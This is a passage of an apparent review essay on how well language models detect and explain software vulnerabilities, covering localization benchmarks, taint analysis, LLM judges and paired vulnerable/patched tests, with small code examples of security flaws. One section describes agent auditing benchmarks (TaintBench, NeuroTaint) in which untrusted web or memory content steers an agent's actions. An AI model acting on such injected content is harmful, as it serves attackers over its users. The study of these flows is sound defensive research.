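*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find vulnerable files, using 500 vulnerabilities from 290 open-source projects. The model receives a general description of one type of weakness, such as path traversal, and can use up to 15 commands to search and read the project. It has to name the files that the later security fix changed. In a separate run, it gets the same description with the fixed version of the project and should report nothing.

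GPT-5.5 had the best F1 for files, at 0.229, with a precision of 0.310 and a recall of 0.221. In 38.4 per cent of the tasks, none of the 27 models found a correct file. The models' average score fell from 0.598 for projects under 100 kilobytes to 0.058 for those over 10 megabytes.

These scores probably understate what a good agent can do. Fifteen commands is a tight limit for a large project, and in about 16 per cent of the tasks GPT-5.5 used nearly all of them without giving an answer. The answer key covers only one fix, so a model would get no credit for finding a different, genuine path traversal flaw in the same project. None of the 27 models is from Anthropic.

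The results on fixed projects are harder to excuse. Priyanshu and colleagues report how often each model named no files. A model that recognised the fix would name no files much more often on the fixed version than on the vulnerable one.

| Model | F1 for files | Silent on vulnerable version | Silent on fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.221–0.229 | 15.8% | 19.2–27.9% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
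| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 29.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.012 | 76.1% | 74.5% |

(The ranges for GPT-5.5 cover two reasoning settings.)

The benchmark counts it as a success when a model reports nothing in a fixed project. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 75 per cent of fixed projects, but it also reported nothing in 70 per cent of the vulnerable ones, so its success rate is little evidence of good judgement. Antares-3B, a small model trained specifically to locate vulnerabilities, nearly matched GPT-5.5 at finding files but reported something in almost every fixed project. Only GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on the two versions, and this is uncertain evidence of understanding because the benchmark also counts technical errors as reporting nothing.

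One would expect this from models that can recognise where a type of weakness might occur but can't tell whether the code already guards against it. A fix often leaves the source, the sink and the path between them in place, so the fixed version still looks like a good place to search.

### Joining sources to sinks

Static analysis tools can only follow data between the sources and sinks on their lists. IRIS, a system from 2024, used a language model to extend those lists for ordinary code. Its benchmark of 120 Java vulnerabilities tests whether a system finds the path the data takes, but not whether the system still reports a vulnerability once the code is safe.

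Lin's later system works similarly, and Lin measured each part's contribution. Removing the inferred sources and sinks lowered recall from 75.4 to 67.5 per cent but barely changed precision. Removing a later step that filters out false alarms lowered precision from 84.3 to 68.4 per cent. In the same comparison, IRIS had a recall of 74.8 per cent and a precision of 81.2 per cent. These numbers are only a rough guide, because many of the test programs are artificial and the paper's text gives a larger drop in recall than its table does. But the pattern makes sense, since a system with a longer list of sources and sinks finds more flows, many of which turn out to be harmless in context.

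Labels that mark where untrusted data enters and where it can do harm are hard to verify. Kishor and colleagues' checker tries to prove that a summary of a function's data flows is complete, and they suggest it could also test summaries from other systems. But such a proof can't establish whether an attacker controls the data or whether its destination is dangerous.

In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) had models browse an Android app's code with tools, decide for themselves what the sources and sinks were, and report the flows between them. The models were looking for leaks of private data, such as a phone's location, but the tracing is the same as for untrusted data. The researchers ran each model several times and kept the flows it reported in most runs.

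On DroidBench, a public set of 190 test cases, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.96 and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B had 0.88. FlowDroid, a widely used static analysis tool, had 0.55, mostly because it missed more than half of the data flows. The two models differed widely on implicit flows, where data affects another value through a condition rather than being copied into it. Gemini scored 0.94 on these, Qwen 0.22 and FlowDroid zero.

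The comparison somewhat understates what FlowDroid can do, because it ran with its default settings and researchers have built extensions for some of the cases it missed. DroidBench may also have been in the models' training data. A smaller test on five real apps is therefore useful. Gemini reported 17 flows that FlowDroid had missed, and two experts who examined the code confirmed 16 of them. Gemini also missed several flows that FlowDroid reported, and nobody knows how many both missed. The experts checked only whether the flows existed, not whether they did any harm.

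### When the check guards the wrong thing

Source-to-sink tracking looks for untrusted data that skips a check, but some flaws involve data that passes one. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova give the example of a shop that accepts a list of single-use coupon codes. This shortened version of their example has the same flaw.

```python
1  def checkout(order, codes):
2      allowed = set()
3      for code in codes:
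4          if is_valid_and_unused(code):
5              allowed.add(code)
6      for code in codes:
7          if code in allowed:
8              apply_discount(order, code)
```

A set keeps only one copy of each value. If a customer submits SAVE50, 30OFF and SAVE50 again, `allowed` contains two codes. But line 6 loops over the original list, which still has three. All three pass the test on line 7, so the customer gets the 50 per cent discount twice. Looping over `allowed` on line 6 would fix the flaw.

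A taint analysis tool would report nothing here, because the customer's codes reach the discount on line 8 only after a check, and every code that passes is valid. The flaw is that the program checks one collection and then acts on another. A model that listed the data dependencies correctly would have the information to find this mismatch, because `code` on line 6 comes from `codes` and not from `allowed`. It would also need the rule that each coupon should count once, which isn't written in the code.

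In the original example, the two loops are in separate functions. Each looks like good code by itself, and the first even removes duplicates. Human reviewers can therefore miss the flaw too.

Another example involves a restaurant bill. A check that runs before the main code rejects negative tips. The check reads the tip from the web address if there is one there, but the main code reads it from the body of the request. A request with a tip of 20 in the address and −50 in the body therefore passes the check, and the restaurant pays the customer. Most tools treat both values as user input, so they don't detect that the program checked one and used the other.

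Konstantinov and Iarlykanova collected 33 such examples, all in Python web applications, and report that the built-in rules of existing static analysis tools found none of them. Custom rules can help. One of theirs requires programmers to store the checked coupons under the same name as the original list, so the unchecked list is no longer there to loop over. They think language models can often reason about flaws like these, but cost more and give less consistent results than static tools.

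### When the data passes through a language model

Suppose the application around `export` lets visitors describe the download they want, and a language model turns each description into a file name. Whether a visitor can control `name` now depends on what the model does with the description, which the program's code doesn't show. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep never treat the model's reply as a source, so they stop tracking the data there. Treating every reply as dangerous would produce many false alarms, because a model may copy its input, summarize it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it.

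Xu and colleagues tested whether models could do better, using 62 Python files that call a language model and contain a dangerous sink. They paired each piece of data that the program inserts into a prompt with each sink, which gave 353 pairs. For each pair, three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled that data could get content through the model's reply into the sink. A majority said yes for 110 pairs. The tested models received the code, prompt, reply and sink, and answered the same question.

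| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | 69.4% | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 68.1% | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen 3.7+, asked directly | 69.6% | 53.9% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek v4, asked directly | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with the question split in two | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.5 was usually right when it reported a flow, but it missed 67 of the 110 flows. Its F1 score was hardly better than a method that doesn't use the code would get.

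The last row shows the researchers' own method. First, three models choose from 25 labels to describe how the inserted data shows up in the reply, for example as an exact copy, a translation or a ranking. The method rules out a pair if the labels indicate that the data had no effect. For the remaining pairs, GPT-5.5 is given only the code and the sink, and judges whether the reply can reach the sink.

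The rise in GPT-5.5's recall from 39.1 to 93.6 per cent must come from the second step, in which it no longer has to work out what another model would do with the data. The labels can't have raised recall, because the labelling step can only turn a yes into a no. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow the code, but had trouble doing so while also judging the other model's behaviour. Running the second step without the labels would show how much they add.

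The form of the reply also mattered. The inserted data could reach the sink in 52 of 61 pairs when the reply contained program code based on that data, but in none of 11 when the reply was a general summary.

Agents create further routes, because they read outside material, choose which tools to use and store notes for later. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built TaintBench to test whether auditing software can detect three kinds of flow in an agent's records:

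- Content from a source appears in an action, perhaps reworded, as when text from a web page ends up in a report.
- A source changes which action the agent takes, although none of its content appears in that action.
- The agent stores content in its memory and uses it in a later session.

The second resembles how `kind` influences the path in `export`. To detect it, Cai and colleagues' auditing tool, NeuroTaint, prompts a language model to assess whether the agent would have done the same thing if the source had contained neutral content.

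TaintBench has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and data from the source should influence the sink in exactly half of them. NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow. Answering yes to every scenario would score 0.667. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers built TaintBench around the flows it was meant to detect.

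The labels also describe what each scenario was meant to do, rather than what the agent did. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the weaker GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached the sink, in which case many of the flows counted as missed never happened.

Opus 4.6 also did well at reviewing the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged in the main test. It judged 179 of the 187 genuine flows unsafe and rejected all 16 false alarms. This was probably a much easier task than the one Xu and colleagues set, because NeuroTaint had already found the source, the sink and the path between them.

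## Does a correct verdict mean the reasoning was correct?

A correct verdict often comes with incorrect reasoning. When researchers compared models' explanations with the known causes of real vulnerabilities, about three in ten correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. Scoring the explanation along with the verdict catches many of these cases, but an explanation can give the right cause and still include steps that the program never takes.

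Suppose a model reports that `export` is vulnerable because an ordinary user who asks for a "summary" can read files outside the permitted folder. The verdict is correct, but line 7 blocks that user. The actual flaw is that line 7 lets an administrator through. A programmer who trusted the explanation might tighten the rules for ordinary users and leave the flaw in place. A benchmark that records only "vulnerable" or "safe" would still mark the model's answer as correct.

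### How a score hides lucky guesses

Suppose half of a benchmark's functions are vulnerable, and a model understands some of them and tosses a coin for the rest. Every wrong verdict is then an unlucky guess, and there should be about as many lucky guesses as unlucky ones. If the model's accuracy is *a*, the share of its correct verdicts that are luck is

(1 − *a*) / *a*

If a model traces some cases correctly and tosses a coin between two verdicts on the rest, luck accounts for two-thirds of its correct verdicts at 60 per cent accuracy, a quarter at 80 per cent, and about one in twenty at 95 per cent. Models don't literally toss coins, but a habit such as flagging every function that copies text can also produce correct verdicts without any tracing.

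A stricter score counts an answer as a success only if the verdict is correct and the explanation identifies the root cause, meaning the mistake that makes the code unsafe and the circumstances in which it matters. A root cause is much harder to guess than a verdict. For `export`, the explanation must describe the administrator's path to line 8.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to score explanations automatically. Its framework, SecLLMHolmes, has 228 pieces of code, each with a reference explanation by a security expert. A model's explanation counted as correct if it passed at least two of three comparisons with the reference: shared wording, a numerical score for similarity in meaning, and a judgment by GPT-4.

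One of their items is a C function that replaces special characters in a user's text. It reserves 128 characters of space, four for each of 32 input characters, but replaces each ampersand with five characters. A version of Google's PaLM 2 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but its explanation was that the function never checks whether the input is too long for the space. The function does check, and rejects any input of 32 characters or more. The overflow happens because the text grows after the check, so that 26 ampersands become 130 characters. Adding the check that the model described as missing would not prevent this.

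The opposite also happened. Another version of PaLM 2 noticed that a program filtered out semicolons but not other characters that let an attacker add commands, but still concluded that the program was safe.

Ullah and colleagues reported a correct reasoning rate, which is the share of explained correct verdicts whose explanations were right. With one prompt, a PaLM 2 model got 24 of 48 verdicts right and explained 15 of those, 14 of them correctly. Its correct reasoning rate was 93 per cent (14 of 15), although it gave a correct verdict with a correct explanation for only 29 per cent of the items (14 of 48). The rate leaves out wrong verdicts and unexplained ones, whereas a joint score includes them by dividing by all the items.

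### Scoring the verdict and the cause together

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They gave ten models 114 real vulnerabilities and the patched version of each, using two prompts, which gave 4,560 answers. One prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, and the other also named a type of weakness to look for. The models, none of them current, ranged from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

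To establish the root causes, the researchers had GPT-5 combine evidence from the public vulnerability record, the code change that fixed the flaw, and developers' discussions, including screenshots. GPT-5 rated its confidence in each report from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers handled every report that scored below 4 or contained a conflict it couldn't resolve. They also checked a random sample of 100 other reports and found that the evidence supported the root cause in all of them, though the error rate among those reports could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

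GPT-5 then judged whether each model's explanation matched the root cause. The joint score treats vulnerable and patched code differently.

| Code | Model's verdict | Explanation matches? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Yes | Flaw found |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | No | Flaw missed |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not considered | Flaw missed |
| Patched | Safe | Not considered | Correctly cleared |
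| Patched | Vulnerable | No | False alarm |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Yes | Correctly cleared |

The last row is lenient because it counts a model as correctly clearing patched code even when the model calls that code vulnerable, as long as it recognises the fix or objects to something other than the repaired flaw. For example, if someone had fixed line 7 of `export`, a model could still call the function vulnerable because of a suspected flaw in `clean` and be marked correct. Lu and colleagues reasonably argue that the model may have found a different problem, but a reviewer would still have to investigate the warning.

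Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725, or 30.3 per cent, came with wrong reasoning. The first version of the paper gave 36.4 per cent.

The verdicts were correct only 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If the models had guessed at random whenever they didn't understand the code, about 90 per cent of their correct verdicts would have been luck. The share of wrong explanations was much lower, which suggests that the models often recognised the weak point but couldn't tell whether someone had fixed it. The models that searched whole projects for vulnerable files had the same problem. For these ten models, the explanation may be a better guide than the verdict to what they understood.

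Two of the researchers read 200 of the faulty explanations and sorted the errors into 12 types. The main problems were misunderstanding the code and reasoning badly about it. Models drew conclusions without evidence, contradicted themselves or extrapolated too far. Some failed to connect a check with the operation it was supposed to protect. A reviewer needs to make that connection between lines 7 and 8 of `export`.

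### Training a model to show its steps

Lu and colleagues also trained small models to write their reasoning as a graph, using a method they call DAGVul. Each step is either a fact taken directly from the code or an inference that cites earlier steps, and every line of reasoning must end in a conclusion about whether that path is safe.

Their example is a C function that copies a user's text into a 100-character buffer if the text passes a filter, which checks for `../` but not for length. The graph therefore ends in two conclusions. The path for text containing `../` is safe because the text is never copied, but any other text is copied whatever its length, so 100 characters or more will overflow the buffer. A model that attributed the vulnerability to path traversal because of the filter would be right that the function is vulnerable but wrong about why.

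On 114 other pieces of code, half of them vulnerable, the training raised Qwen3-8B's joint F1 from 53.9 to 71.0 per cent when the prompt didn't name a weakness. The published percentages imply that the model found 33 flaws instead of 31 and raised 3 false alarms instead of 27. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. This helps anyone who has to read the reports, but the model hardly got better at explaining real flaws.

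### The same flaw in rewritten code

A model can give the correct root cause of a published vulnerability from memory. Lu and colleagues tried to make this harder, and to test whether explanations depend on how the code looks, by rewriting 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial programs with known weaknesses. They used 26 kinds of change that should preserve a program's behaviour, and left the lines responsible for the flaw unchanged. They also removed comments that gave the answer away, compiled every new version, and had three models vote on whether it still did the same thing.

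The scores below are joint F1 scores for six of the ten models, followed by the average for all ten.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Original, weakness named | Rewritten, weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8% | 12.0% | 68.9% | 44.2% |
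| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Average of all ten | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |

The average score fell by 26.7 percentage points, half its original value, when the prompt didn't name the weakness, and by 14.5 points when it did. The recall figures are consistent with 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the rewritten one, but a difference of two programs can't explain drops this large.

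Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on rewritten code rose from 22.9 to 80.0 per cent when the prompt named the weakness, so it could evidently still follow most of the flaws. Without the hint, it may have reported a different problem, perhaps one that the rewriting made more conspicuous, and the judge would have counted that as a miss. The larger drop without the hint therefore partly measures which problem a model reports. The drop that remains with the hint is better evidence that irrelevant changes disrupt the reasoning.

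### How far to trust a model as judge

These results depend on one language model grading another. Lu and colleagues checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements by hand and found that 94.75 per cent were correct. GPT-5 was wrong in 9 per cent of the cases where it found a mismatch, but in only 1.5 per cent of those where it found a match. If those rates also hold for the correct verdicts alone, the share with wrong reasoning is closer to 29 per cent than 30. GPT-5 also wrote most of the reference explanations, so anything it misunderstood could affect both the reference and the grade.

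Liu and Böhme (2026) found similar accuracy in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, where they used GPT-5.4 to judge explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose a judge from another company because models tend to favour answers from their own family. GPT-5.4 agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and in the other two it rejected correct explanations. The researchers then checked every match it had accepted in the study and found one mistake.

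In both studies, though, the judge only had to decide whether an explanation agreed with a reference explanation about the cause, not whether every step was correct. An explanation of `export` could well pass if it correctly identified the administrator's route as the cause but wrongly stated that `clean` runs on every request.

### Checking the steps with VERA

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERA, a tool that checks an explanation against the code without using a reference explanation. The paper's main example, shortened here, is a C function that removes an entry from a cache, a store of data that a program keeps for quick access.

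```c
1  void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
2      entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
3      if (!e) return;
4      cache_remove(cache, key);  /* removes entry e */
5      if (--e->refs == 0) {
6          free(e->name);
7          free(e);
8          audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
9      }
10 }
```

In C, `free` releases memory so that the program can reuse it. The function has a use-after-free flaw, which means it uses memory after freeing it. Lines 6 and 7 free the entry's name and then the entry itself, but line 8 reads the name to write a log message. The comment on line 4 is out of date, because `cache_remove` only removes the key from an index and frees nothing.

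In the example, a model correctly reports a use-after-free but relies on the comment, so it wrongly concludes that line 4 frees the entry and that line 5 is the first to misuse it. A second model, acting as judge, also relies on the comment and finds nothing wrong with the explanation. A programmer who trusted them might change the code to read the reference count before calling `cache_remove` and leave line 8 unchanged.

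VERA has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing a prose explanation. The record treats each piece of memory as null, allocated or freed, so a use-after-free is any access to freed memory. The model lists the relevant pointers and operations, traces each change of state along each path, names the weaknesses it found, and gives a verdict. These are the main entries for the mistaken explanation.

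| Part of the record | What the model recorded | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Line 4 frees `e`; line 5 reads it | Lines 6 and 7 free memory; line 8 reads it |
| Change of state | `e` becomes freed at line 4 | `e` becomes freed at line 7 |
| Weakness | Use-after-free at line 5 | Use-after-free at line 8 |
| Verdict | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Three of VERA's checks can detect the mistake. One compares the list of operations with the code and finds that the list leaves out both calls to `free` and the read on line 8. Another flags the claim that `cache_remove` frees the entry, because nothing in the code supports it. A third finds a change of state at line 4 that no operation there could cause.

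Most of VERA's eight checks use fixed rules and a parser, which breaks source code into its parts. VERA uses a language model to look for unsupported assumptions, to check aliases (different names for the same memory), and to do part of the check that the verdict follows from the record.

### Planting errors to test the judge

With a structured record, researchers can test a judge without asking people to label mistakes in real explanations. Hu and colleagues copied records written by Claude Sonnet 5, preferring ones in which VERA had found no errors, and planted a known error in each copy. For example, they deleted a step, added a variable that doesn't exist or reversed the verdict. They made 2,768 altered records for five types of weakness and compared VERA with language models that did all eight checks themselves.

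The table gives the share of planted errors that each judge caught, as a range across the types of weakness. VERA used GPT-4.1 here for the checks that need a language model.

| What the judge checks | VERA | GPT-4.1 alone | Mistral Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations match the code | 53–68% | 53–75% | 98–100% |
| No unsupported assumptions | 20–47% | 25–47% | 90–100% |
| The trace uses only declared paths | 100% | 68–75% | 99–100% |
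| No evidence from code that cannot run | 44–91% | 20–35% | 100% |
| No missing steps | 59–71% | 10–44% | 94–100% |
| Each change of state has a valid cause | 100% | 0–50% | 100% |
| Aliases share the same state | 17–33% | 0–33% | 50–100% |
| The verdict follows from the record | 100% | 86–100% | 89–100% |

VERA's fixed rules clearly outperform GPT-4.1 on most of the checks they cover. A rule that compares two lists can't overlook a missing step, as a model reading a smooth account easily can. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral Large's high scores to raising too many alarms. That fits some checks, such as the one for declared paths, where Mistral Large wrongly flagged 9 to 26 per cent of the records with other errors. But it also caught more scope errors and missing steps than VERA did, while wrongly flagging at most 2 per cent of the records with other errors. A language model's accuracy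 as a judge evidently depends a great deal on the model and the check.

The planted errors test whether VERA detects a particular kind of mistake. They are weaker evidence that the mistakes it reports in unaltered records are real, because the researchers excluded errors that the judge had reported before the alteration.

Six models wrote records for code drawn from 851 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. The study's main finding is that VERA found errors in these records about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. For example, it found an invalid change of state in 39 per cent of records in each group. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But one of their comparisons implies that VERA found an error in at least 91 per cent of records. Because so few records were free of errors, it's hard to tell a serious mistake in reasoning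 from a badly completed form.

They also report that a judge reading ordinary prose missed 87 per cent of the flawed cases that VERA found. That figure depends on VERA's findings being correct. The judge and VERA also checked different texts. The model wrote the prose explanation separately from the record, so some errors in the record may not have appeared in the prose.

### An audit by hand

The same study includes an audit that doesn't depend on VERA. Two security experts read ordinary explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions. Each pair consisted of a function with a use-after-free and its fixed version.

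| Model | Verdicts correct | Use-after-free named | Both versions called vulnerable | Cites outside knowledge | Claims the code can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 44% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | 0% | 22% |

The second column of figures is the share of vulnerable functions for which the model named the right type of weakness. GPT-5.5's accuracy and false alarms imply that it flagged about 69 per cent of the vulnerable functions, so it named the right weakness in fewer than a quarter of its correct warnings. Some of the other warnings may have described the right mistake under a different label, as could happen with CWE-22 and CWE-23. But the gap is so wide that the verdicts alone are a poor measure of what these models found.

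Only Sonnet 5 often cited outside knowledge, such as the number of a published vulnerability, and the experts judged 61 per cent of those citations wrong. The other models cited it too rarely to give a meaningful error rate. The result covers only Sonnet 5 on one type of weakness, so it doesn't show that most such citations are wrong in general.

Some of the citations that Hu and colleagues count as wrong are debatable. For example, Sonnet 5 cited CVE-2019-6974, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, for a function in the Linux kernel. The entry describes a reference-counting mistake in that function that leads to a use-after-free, but Hu and colleagues count the citation as an error because they say the entry concerns reference counting and not a use-after-free. Sonnet 5's actual mistake was to call the fixed version vulnerable too.

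### Can anyone judge a function in isolation?

One objection to these tests is that a single function, like `export`, may not contain enough information for a sound verdict. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and found that every one needed context from outside the function. In one case, a function would crash if an argument were null, but whether that ever happens depends on the code that calls it.

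*VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel. A function uses the result of a call without checking whether it is null. The called function passes the work to another, which returns null when memory runs out. Small models such as Qwen3-4B consistently classified the first function as safe until they were given the code of the other two.

If the context is missing, a model can reach the correct verdict only by assuming the right facts, remembering the case or guessing. This is a strong argument against scoring verdicts alone. It also complicates the manual audit, where the experts marked claims about unseen code as impossible to confirm. For example, when Sonnet 5 called one kernel function safe, it relied on a convention about how the kernel calls such functions, as an experienced kernel programmer might have done.

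Missing context can't be the only reason models give the wrong cause. Lu and colleagues gave their models the surrounding functions, type definitions and global variables, and the models still often got the cause wrong. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) also reports that adding context alone doesn't solve the problem. Letting a model choose what to read may work better. In a small exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex reached joint F1 scores of 78.5 and 81.4 per cent when they could search the project themselves.

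Liu and Böhme offer a different reply, though Böhme also co-wrote *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They ask under what conditions a function would be unsafe, rather than asking for a verdict. Their system, Creed, infers the programmer's assumptions, then assesses whether each is reasonable and when it would fail. For example, a sign-in function returned the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, to hide which accounts existed. Creed identified that aim and found that the function did extra work only when the account existed. An attacker could therefore tell the two cases apart by timing the response.

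Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities with Creed's instructions, compared with 34 with its ordinary thinking mode and a simpler prompt. But it produced 310 findings in the process, about eight for each vulnerability it explained. The researchers inspected the first finding for each function and judged 37 of the 50 correct, including 14 that described a real vulnerability other than the known one. In 10 of the 13 false alarms, Creed had worked out the dangerous condition correctly, but other code prevented it from occurring.

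When a model gives a conditional answer, graders can judge its reasoning fairly without the rest of the program. Someone still has to find out whether the condition can occur. A model could also earn credit by listing every way a function might fail, so the number of findings should be reported with the score.

### Does the explanation show how the model decided?

The other objection is that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that found written reasoning unreliable, both in general language tasks and in work on code. A model might recognise a vulnerability from memory and then write a plausible explanation. It might also reason soundly but describe its reasoning badly.

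Some of VERA's own results support this objection. In one record, Sonnet 5 recorded a pointer being set to null and then used in the next step, yet reported that the code was free of null-pointer flaws. A verdict based on that trace would have reported the flaw. Across the six models, 50 to 69 per cent of the records failed the check that the verdict follows from the trace. Some of those failures may be careless form-filling, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the record faithfully describes how the model decided. Training such as DAGVul doesn't settle whether it does, because it rewards a model for what it writes.

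The objection matters less for someone who has to repair the code. They will act on the explanation, so it needs to be correct whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. An explanation that blames line 4 of the cache function is harmful even if the model recognised the flaw on line 8.

Whether the reasoning was correct matters more when the goal is to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar code. A correct explanation is better evidence than a correct verdict because it is harder to produce by luck, but a model can also recall an explanation from memory. Questions about a program's intermediate values are harder to answer from memory, although the model may not use those answers to reach its verdict. A more direct test is to change the code so that the correct verdict changes, and see whether the model's verdict changes too.

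## Do the answers hold when the code is changed?

Models often fail to distinguish code changes that should alter their answers from those that should not. In 2026, rewriting programs without changing their behaviour still made capable agents miss flaws that they could find in the originals. Most models also usually gave the same verdict on a vulnerable function and its repaired version.

### Two opposite tests

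One test is to rewrite the code without changing what it does, so the correct answer stays the same. In `export`, we could rename `name` to `item` and `kind` to `mode`, and swap lines 2 and 3. An administrator can still get an uncleaned name to `read_file`, so the verdict should still be "vulnerable". CoRE (2026) applies the same idea to output prediction by using several correct solutions to each problem.

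The opposite test makes a small edit that adds or removes a flaw, so the correct answer changes. Moving the cleaning call out of its branch is enough to fix `export`:

```python
name = request.args["file"]
kind = request.args["kind"]
name = clean(name)
path = BASE + "/" + name
```

The program now cleans every name, so the verdict should be "safe". A harmless-looking edit can also make the program less safe. If line 5 of the original read `clean(name)` instead of `name = clean(name)`, the program would call the cleaning function but throw away the result. Ordinary users who ask for a "report" could then get outside the folder too.

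A model needs to pass both tests. One that calls everything vulnerable passes the first perfectly, because its verdict never changes.

Renaming can also remove evidence. The nine lines of `export` don't include the body of `clean`, so a reviewer who sees only `export` has to judge what `clean` does from its name. Renaming it `f1` throughout the program wouldn't change the program's behaviour, but it would give that reviewer good reason to change their verdict.

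### Scoring a pair

The second test most often uses a vulnerable/patched pair. The model judges each version separately, which gives four possible outcomes. The last three columns show the average results for 100 pairs if a model ignored the code.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Always answers "vulnerable" | Tosses a coin | Answers "vulnerable" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
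| Both right | vulnerable | safe | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| Both called vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | 100 | 25 | 81 |
| Both called safe | safe | safe | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Reversed | safe | vulnerable | 0 | 25 | 9 |

All three methods have an accuracy of 50 per cent. The one that always answers "vulnerable" gets 100 of the 200 functions right but does not get any pair right. It also has the highest F1, at 67 per cent.

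The share of pairs with both answers right also has a weakness, because a coin toss scores 25 per cent on average. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, therefore subtract the share of pairs with both answers wrong to get a net score. A model that flags functions at random has an average net score of zero, however often it flags them. If every answer is usable, the net score equals twice the accuracy minus 100 per cent, so it contains the same information as accuracy on the same pairs. Their criticism of scores for single functions therefore applies to F1 but not really to accuracy.

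### PrimeVul and its predecessors

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced the four outcomes along with PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. They built PrimeVul because existing datasets had serious faults. Developers of those datasets usually collected security fixes and labelled every function a fix touched as vulnerable, although programmers often change unrelated functions at the same time.

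Three reviewers examined 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. In CodeXGLUE, which was widely used, only 24 per cent of these functions were actually vulnerable. An earlier check of four other datasets had found that between 25 and 60 per cent were. In SVEN, which experts had labelled by hand, the figure was 94 per cent, but the dataset had only 803 vulnerable functions.

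Duplicates were another problem. In the CVEfixes dataset, 18.9 per cent of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set. The BigVul dataset contained identical functions with contradictory labels.

PrimeVul counts a function as vulnerable if it is the only one a security fix changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability points to it. In the same manual check, 86 per cent of the labels from the first rule and 92 per cent from the second were correct. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and put the newest code in the test set.

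StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 68.26 per cent when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09 per cent on PrimeVul, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised its score only to 18.05 per cent. Some of the gap is because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which by itself lowers F1. They make up less than 3 per cent of the test set, so a model that called every function safe would be more than 97 per cent accurate.

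GPT-4, told to reason step by step, got both answers right on 12.94 per cent of the pairs, compared with 22.70 per cent for random guessing. It scored lower because it called both versions vulnerable in more than half of the pairs. Ding and colleagues concluded that it did no better than guessing, but this was slightly unfair. GPT-4 got both answers right on 73 of the 564 pairs and both wrong on 47. A random guesser would get about equal numbers of each, so GPT-4 was probably using the code a little.

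PrimeVul is still a standard test, although it draws much more on some projects than others. *SBVUL* (2026) found that 43 per cent of the 414 test pairs whose source code could still be retrieved come from TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim.

### Pair results in 2026

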